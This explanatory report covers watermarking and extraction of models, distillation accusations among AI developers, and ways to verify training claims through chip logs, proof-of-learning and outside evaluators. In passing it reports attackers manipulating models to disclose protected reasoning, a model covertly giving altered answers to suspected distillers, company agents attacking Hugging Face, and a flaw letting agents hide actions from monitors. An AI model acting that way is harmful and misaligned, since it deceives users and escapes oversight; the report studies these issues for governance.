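Even the weakest result, on CIFAR-10, let the owner claim ownership of the copy at 95% confidence with just under 100 queries. An owner who scans many models would need a stricter threshold and so more queries. The results also varied a lot between runs. On CIFAR-10 the average was 19 points with a standard deviation of 12, so some copies probably carried almost no mark.

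The thief could not easily remove the watermark. Deleting the units that ordinary images rarely activate brought the watermark's success rate below 20% only when the copy had also lost more than 40 percentage points of accuracy. A thief who serves the copy through his own interface could instead filter out suspicious inputs. The best filter caught 99.9% of the watermarked images, but it also rejected enough ordinary images to lower accuracy by 7 percentage points.

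The method depends on keeping the trigger and the two classes secret. In one attack, the thief knew everything except the classes and trained his copy to separate the groups again. On Fashion-MNIST, the watermark's success rate fell from 49% to 23% when he guessed the classes wrong and to 6% when he guessed right. Ten classes give 90 possible pairs, and trying them all would take more computation than the theft saves. But an owner who reveals her trigger in one lawsuit also reveals it to every other thief with a copy of that model.

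Adding the mark also requires training on 1.5 to 2 times as much data. Jia and colleagues found that the method worked less well as the number of classes grew, and left larger tasks as an open problem.

### Why encoders give more away

Both defences were designed for classifiers. Encoders are easier to copy because each output conveys more information. A label from 1,000 classes conveys at most 10 bits. An encoder trained on ImageNet returns 2,048 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 32 bits each, though many of those bits are redundant.

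Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*. They stole an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, once by imitating its representations and once by imitating only the labels from a classifier built on top of it. The table gives the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on each copy for three tasks.

| Task | Owner's encoder | Copied from representations | Copied from labels |
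|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 75.5% | 66.9% |
| STL-10 | 67.9% | 64.6% | 56.0% |
| SVHN | 65.1% | 69.6% | 38.1% |

The gap was widest for house numbers, a task unrelated to the labels the thief collected. A representation contains information about shapes and textures that other tasks can use, whereas a label only identifies which of ten objects a photograph shows.

The best copy of this encoder reached 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 9,000 queries, fewer than the 50,000 images the owner trained on. The attacker had the correct labels for the query images, and the best copy made without them reached 76.9%. A larger encoder, trained on ImageNet, was harder to copy. After 250,000 queries, a copy was within two points of the original on pictures of clothing (90.2% against 91.9%) but 14 points behind on CIFAR-100.

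Dziedzic and colleagues found that no existing defence transferred well to encoders. Proof-of-work puzzles rely on teacher models that vote on classes, and encoders don't output classes. Customers also use encoders for all kinds of tasks, so the owner can't define a normal query and could only give everyone the same small puzzle. Adding random noise to the representations lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 10% and honest users' accuracy by 1% to 2%, but the attacker in that test didn't try to work around the noise.

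They were more hopeful about watermarks. They trained an encoder so that its representations revealed whether an image had been rotated by less or more than 180 degrees, which encoders don't normally need to represent. Copies made with 10,000 queries inherited enough of this to give a p-value of about $10^{-13}$ on CIFAR-10. An ordinary encoder did no better than guessing. An ownership claim based on this watermark would fail if other developers happened to train encoders that represent rotation.

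### Accusations of distillation at scale

Commercial language models return whole paragraphs, so each answer gives an extractor far more information than a label would. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of extracting Claude's capabilities, attributing over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One proxy service that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with other customers' requests. According to Anthropic, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

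Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, payment methods and request metadata, some of which it traced to individual staff. Unlike dataset inference or a watermark, this evidence concerns who sent the queries and is little help in determining what anyone trained on the answers. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly when it published.

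OpenAI's accusation concerned what it calls protected reasoning, the notes a model writes before it answers. OpenAI normally shows customers only a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, says the operators manipulated the models into writing out the reasoning and did not break the company's encryption. The customer's software holds the reasoning as an encrypted block and sends it back with each request. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the operators copied such blocks into other conversations and asked a model there to decrypt and transcribe them.

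On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 of these requests from more than 4,000 users, an average of fewer than four each. A per-account limit would have to be unreasonably strict to catch that. OpenAI found the operation through wording the requests shared, and traced related activity to a cluster of more than 15,000 users.

OpenAI attributed a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether all the operators worked together. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* pointed out that OpenAI also published no success rate. Moonshot had denied in July that its model Kimi K3 came from distillation.

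The NSA, CISA and FBI went furthest, calling distillation the core of the six Chinese firms' development strategy and dating the campaigns back to late 2024. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after that period and months after R1's release. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. China rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) observed that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

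### What the developers changed

In June 2026 Anthropic had to apologise for one of its defences. Its model Fable 5 could give worse or altered answers to people it suspected of distillation, without telling them (WinBuzzer, 2026). After researchers protested, the company switched to a visible fallback, in which an older model answers the flagged request and the user can see that it has. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that Anthropic had "made the wrong tradeoff". Three months later, the American agencies recommended that developers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, much as Anthropic had just stopped doing. The agencies also reported that distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so they may notice hidden changes sooner than honest users do.

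Since then both companies have concentrated on protecting the reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The company restricted the movement of reasoning between accounts and added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the classifier's false positive rate as below 0.1%, which means it could still block up to 1,000 of every million ordinary requests.

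The 90% to 99% figures cover reasoning but not the ordinary answers that a distiller can still collect. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the figures come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

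OpenAI also studied how much seeing a model's reasoning helps someone copy the model. It trained two copies of the same student model, one on the teacher's exact reasoning and the other on what customers can normally see. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the first student usually did better after initial training. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The result also suggests that a distiller can learn a good deal from the visible answers alone.

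### Toronto's ideas at this scale

The closest commercial equivalent to the puzzles is Anthropic's charge for some of the requests that its safeguards block. Anthropic introduced it on 24 September to make repeated attempts more expensive, and it applies even when the customer gets no answer. Dziedzic and colleagues wanted the burden to grow with the information a user had extracted, whereas this charge applies only after a classifier flags a request. An honest customer whose request is wrongly flagged can therefore be charged for nothing, while users who solved the puzzles still got an answer.

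Nobody has shown that the calibrated puzzles would work for a large language model. The owner would have to train 50 or more expensive teacher models on separate parts of the data and find a way to combine their votes on a paragraph of text instead of a class label. She would also face attacks spread across thousands of accounts that each send a few requests, which the 2022 experiments did not test. Anthropic and OpenAI instead look for coordination between accounts, which doesn't require estimating how much a single query reveals.

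Neither approach stops somebody who buys records of other people's conversations. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been doing this with logs from legitimate accounts. The buyer sends no queries, so the provider can't ban his account or make him solve a puzzle. An entangled watermark could in principle still end up in his model, because the answers to ordinary questions carry it, whoever asked them. But Jia and colleagues tested their watermark only on classifiers with at most 100 classes, and neither the countermeasures that Anthropic listed in February nor the agencies' three immediate recommendations include a watermark.

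## Checking developers' and governments' claims about training

A government that limits AI training, or has agreed with another government to limit it, has to check claims about training even when nobody is accused of stealing a model. It may want to know how much computation a developer used, which data the developer included or excluded, and whether the training run stayed within an agreed limit.

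In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a system for checking claims about how a model was trained. Shavit argues that a verifier with a full training record could learn how much computation the training used, whether the training text contained code for hacking, and what share of the steps used reinforcement learning (training on the model's own graded attempts). The verifier could also test the finished model. A rule could combine these checks, for example by capping the test scores of any model that had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code.

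### Why a regulated developer would cheat differently

A model's owner uses proof-of-learning to show that she did a lot of training, but a regulated developer may want to understate how much training he did or misreport the data he used.

A developer may be willing to spend more on forging a training record than a model thief would. Shavit points out that a developer might pay double the cost of a training run to break a rule unnoticed. The developer also has the true record, which a thief lacks, and can edit it instead of inventing one.

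A developer who had trained on forbidden data could use Fang and colleagues' forgery with a tiny learning rate to put permitted data in the record and still pass the original 2021 check. Their proportional threshold prevents this, but a developer who swaps only a few examples in genuine batches could still stay within a loose tolerance.

He can also split a run to stay under a limit. Suppose the limit is $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and he uses $1.5 \times 10^{26}$. He could report two runs of $7.5 \times 10^{25}$ each and claim that the second began from newly initialised weights, when it really began from the final weights of the first. Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can recompute them. Fine-tuning an existing model would then have to count as a continuation of the earlier run.

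### From the chip to the training record

In Shavit's system, governments would first monitor the factories that make advanced chips and keep a directory of who owns each chip. Large training runs need thousands of specialised processors, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough to train large models efficiently.

Each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The developer would store the copy, and the chip would keep a hash of it or send the hash to a server the verifier trusts. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before a copy.

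For every snapshot, the developer must supply a training transcript, a record of the data, settings and checkpoints of the run that produced the snapshot. One chip holds only a fragment of a large model, but the fragment contains millions or billions of values, so another run is very unlikely to produce the same ones. The developer must also keep transcripts for small runs, because a fragment does not reveal the size of its run.

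Inspectors then visit randomly chosen chips or have them shipped, with the sensitive storage removed, to a neutral site. They check the serial number, compare the chip's log with the developer's reports and look for tampering. An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but most such attacks leave damage that an inspector would find.

The verifier needs to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. A single random inspection finds evidence of the run with probability

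$$q = \left(1 - e^{-fT_m}\right) \cdot \frac{H}{aTC}$$

Here $H$ is the size of the run in operations, $T$ is its length in days, $a$ is the number of operations a chip does per day, $C$ is the number of chips the developer owns, $f$ is the number of snapshots per chip per day, and $T_m$ is the length of the monitoring period in days. The run needs $H/(aT)$ chips, so $H/(aTC)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The bracket is the chance that the chip logged at least one snapshot during the period. To catch the run with probability $p$, the verifier has to inspect $s$ chips in each period:

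$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T} \cdot \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

A run of $10^{25}$ operations would occupy about 314 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for a year. If the developer owns 100,000 of these chips and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, inspecting one chip at random has about a 0.3% chance of finding evidence of the run. About 770 inspections a year give a 90% chance of finding it. The table shows Shavit's figures for runs of other sizes.

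| Size of the run (operations) | Inspections per year, 100,000 chips | Inspections per year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{23}$ (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| $10^{25}$ | 771 | 77,200 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. For a world with 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of $10^{25}$ operations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. If the limit stays fixed, the number of inspectors needed rises over time, because faster chips let a developer finish the same run with fewer chips. Shavit's guarantee also covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't show a violation.

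### Where the proofs fit

Proof-of-learning is relevant when the verifier has to decide whether a transcript really leads to the logged weights. Shavit borrowed the method of re-running selected training intervals from Jia and colleagues but set a stricter goal, called proof-of-training-transcript. The verifier should accept any true transcript with high probability and finish within a set time. Nobody should be able to turn the true transcript into a substantially different one that passes, even with far more computation than the original run took. Shavit had no protocol that met this goal. The same year, he developed proof-of-training-data with Choi and Duvenaud, but they showed only that it resists the attacks they tested.

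He did suggest two ways to make forgery harder. The chips could log a hash of the data and settings before training begins, when the developer does not yet know which weights the chips will capture and so cannot prepare a false record that ends at them. The verifier can also keep some of her tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, because the developer has to commit to his transcript before he learns how she will examine it. Jia and colleagues, by contrast, suggested that the law could prescribe the acceptable thresholds.

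*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) reported that nobody could yet run proof-of-learning at the scale of the largest models or make it robust to forgery. It also found gaps in the data tests by Choi and colleagues, beyond the limits they had acknowledged, such as not covering reinforcement learning. The tests required the developer to disclose confidential information, and nobody had tried them against several attacks at once or on models other than language models.

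Some of this has improved. Exact replay removes the randomness that Reuel and colleagues listed as an obstacle, though with a fivefold slowdown and so far only for a model with 1.6 billion weights. Liu and Sharma hash each batch when the trainer uses it, so the trainer should not need a complete dataset at the start. But their guarantee against a trainer who falsely claims to have left data out applies only if the verifier can see both the model and the training data. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed proof-of-learning as needing research and development before inspectors could use it. *OVIG* (2026), which compares gradients and tolerates ordinary numerical differences, treats bit-for-bit replay as hard to deploy in optimised training systems.

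### Runs that nobody declared

All these proofs concern a run that the developer has declared. If the developer presents a perfect record of a permitted run, the verifier knows that the run took place, but the developer may have trained a second model on other chips. Shavit acknowledged this when he suggested that companies publish hashes of their transcripts, which would be good practice but would not rule out other, undisclosed models.

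*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore separates declared from undeclared computation. For declared work, the verifier checks that models came from the claimed process and have the required properties. To check for undeclared work, she has to account for all activity in known data centres and show that there are no hidden ones.

Proof-of-learning can help check claims about known data centres if the verifier combines it with power meters. Suppose the readings suggest that a data centre did 100 units of computation in a month, and the declared runs account for 70. The developer then has to explain the other 30. The developer could hide a secret run by claiming that the declared ones were inefficient, so the verifier also needs to estimate how efficiently they should have run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists that estimate among the unsolved problems.

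Another approach, described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), is for the verifier to hash and timestamp all traffic in and out of a data centre. The developer must later show that its declared work matches the hashes. The paper explicitly leaves undeclared data centres to other work.

Finding undeclared computing mostly means tracking hardware. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but Reuel and colleagues noted that nobody could reliably tell where a chip was after export. One idea is to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer signals from trusted servers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys the technical options but excludes consumer chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide computing under the sea and whether heat, sound or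 images would reveal it. It calls undeclared facilities a critical challenge and says it was unclear whether underwater ones could train frontier models.

Shavit's system would not cover every chip. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use by 2023, many without the security features his firmware needs. The chips also run climate models and other work that is hard to distinguish from training, so he would exempt some chips at first. A verifier could then say only that no forbidden run took place on the chips the developer let her monitor. Someone who finished a forbidden run elsewhere could copy the weights without leaving a trace.

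Because of such gaps, much of the evidence for verifying a treaty would come from people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as the closest to ready, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines agreements that would also halt research on better algorithms, which can need far less hardware than a large training run. Scher lists 28 candidate methods, including search warrants, intelligence gathering and reviews of training code, but warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

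Undeclared runs become more dangerous the longer an agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause frontier development while their supply of computing power keeps growing. The more computing power a country has, the sooner a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other side has to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds through month 18.9, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These numbers depend on the example's assumptions, but they suggest that cheaper monitoring could make cooperation last considerably longer.

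### Secrets and the cost of repetition

Developers will not give a rival government their weights and data, so Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster checks the developer's files against hashes the developer supplied earlier, repeats selected intervals of the training run, and reports only whether the record passed. It can also test whether the model complies with the rules.

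Two governments would have to agree that neither had tampered with the cluster, and Reuel and colleagues list this as an open problem. The cluster must also reproduce the developer's calculations closely enough to check them, even though the developer's machines may be different and may change every year.

How much of the training a verifier must repeat depends on what the verifier hopes to catch. Suppose a developer trained a model on 100,000 chips for 100 days and saved 10,000 checkpoints. If the developer falsified a tenth of the intervals between checkpoints, rerunning 20 intervals chosen at random would probably reveal the falsification. That would take 0.2% of the original computation, or 20 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips.

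But if the developer used forbidden data in only 10 intervals, the verifier would need about 2,060 checks for a 90% chance of finding one. That is a fifth of the run, and repeating it would occupy the same cluster for more than five years. Shavit hoped the whole system would add about 1% to the cost of training, since developers would resist 20%. A 1% budget is enough to catch wholesale fabrication but would probably miss a small amount of hidden data. Tests that need less computation, such as Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests, could find suspicious intervals first and so reduce the work for some kinds of cheating.

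### An announced training pause

In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold but continued smaller training runs and evaluations.

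OpenAI began a second pause in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

No record of a training run could confirm either pause, because the claim is that something did not happen. OpenAI could have published a hash of a model's weights on the first day and shown on the last day that the file had not changed, but the company could still have trained a copy.

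Shavit's chip logs would give better evidence. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and secretly keeps 1,000 of them training during an 11-day pause. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, each of those 1,000 has a 67% chance of recording the forbidden run. The verifier would need to inspect about 340 randomly chosen chips for a 90% chance of catching the developer.

For the August pause, she would also have to distinguish forbidden training from the smaller runs that OpenAI openly continued. She would need a transcript for each snapshot and an agreed definition of "smaller-scale", because a power meter could not tell the two apart. The paused work was reinforcement learning, which Choi and colleagues' protocol does not cover.

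The public accounts of the pauses come from OpenAI. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Their review covered the safeguards and would not have shown whether training had stopped.

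### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, assign an internal team to check those controls, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

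The auditor judges whether the controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord neither sets up a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Proof-of-learning seems to add little to such an audit, because the commitments described in these accounts set no limit on computation or data that a training record could be checked against.

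Undeclared training runs are still a problem. If a company says it monitored all its powerful models during training, the auditor can examine the monitoring on every run she knows about, but she relies on the company for a complete list of runs. Comparing that list with the company's records of chip use would be a sensible first check and would need no new technology.

Outside testing also has problems. Evaluators and the companies told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the science is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Without uniform rules, evaluators also have much less power than the companies they assess. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, was created on 4 October and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027.

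### What outside evaluators can see

In late 2026, the closest thing to an outside check on training is the work of third-party evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic has given six METR researchers roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without the company's approval, though Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, including details of a model's architecture. METR could therefore study how a training run worked, but readers may be unable to repeat the check.

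OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

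Among other claims, Apollo will test OpenAI's statement that its training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers. Apollo's team of six has four months and will receive selected checkpoints, the relevant training data and records of changes made during training. If OpenAI left out an inconvenient dataset, Apollo might not notice.

An assessor inside the company could use the methods for checking training records. She could rerun training between a few pairs of consecutive checkpoints she received and see whether the supplied data lead from one to the next. Most of the usual obstacles would be smaller there. The weights and data would stay on the company's machines, and using the same chips as the original run would keep hardware noise low. Even reinforcement learning would be easier to check, because the data exist once the run is over. She could repeat the updates,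 though she would need a separate test to confirm that the model had produced the attempts in the record.

Apollo's published plan relies on evidence from training, safety testing and internal use, and does not require repeating any training. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee that it cannot establish independently, it may publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers.

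Independence is a concern at Anthropic too. The company named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are not yet settled.
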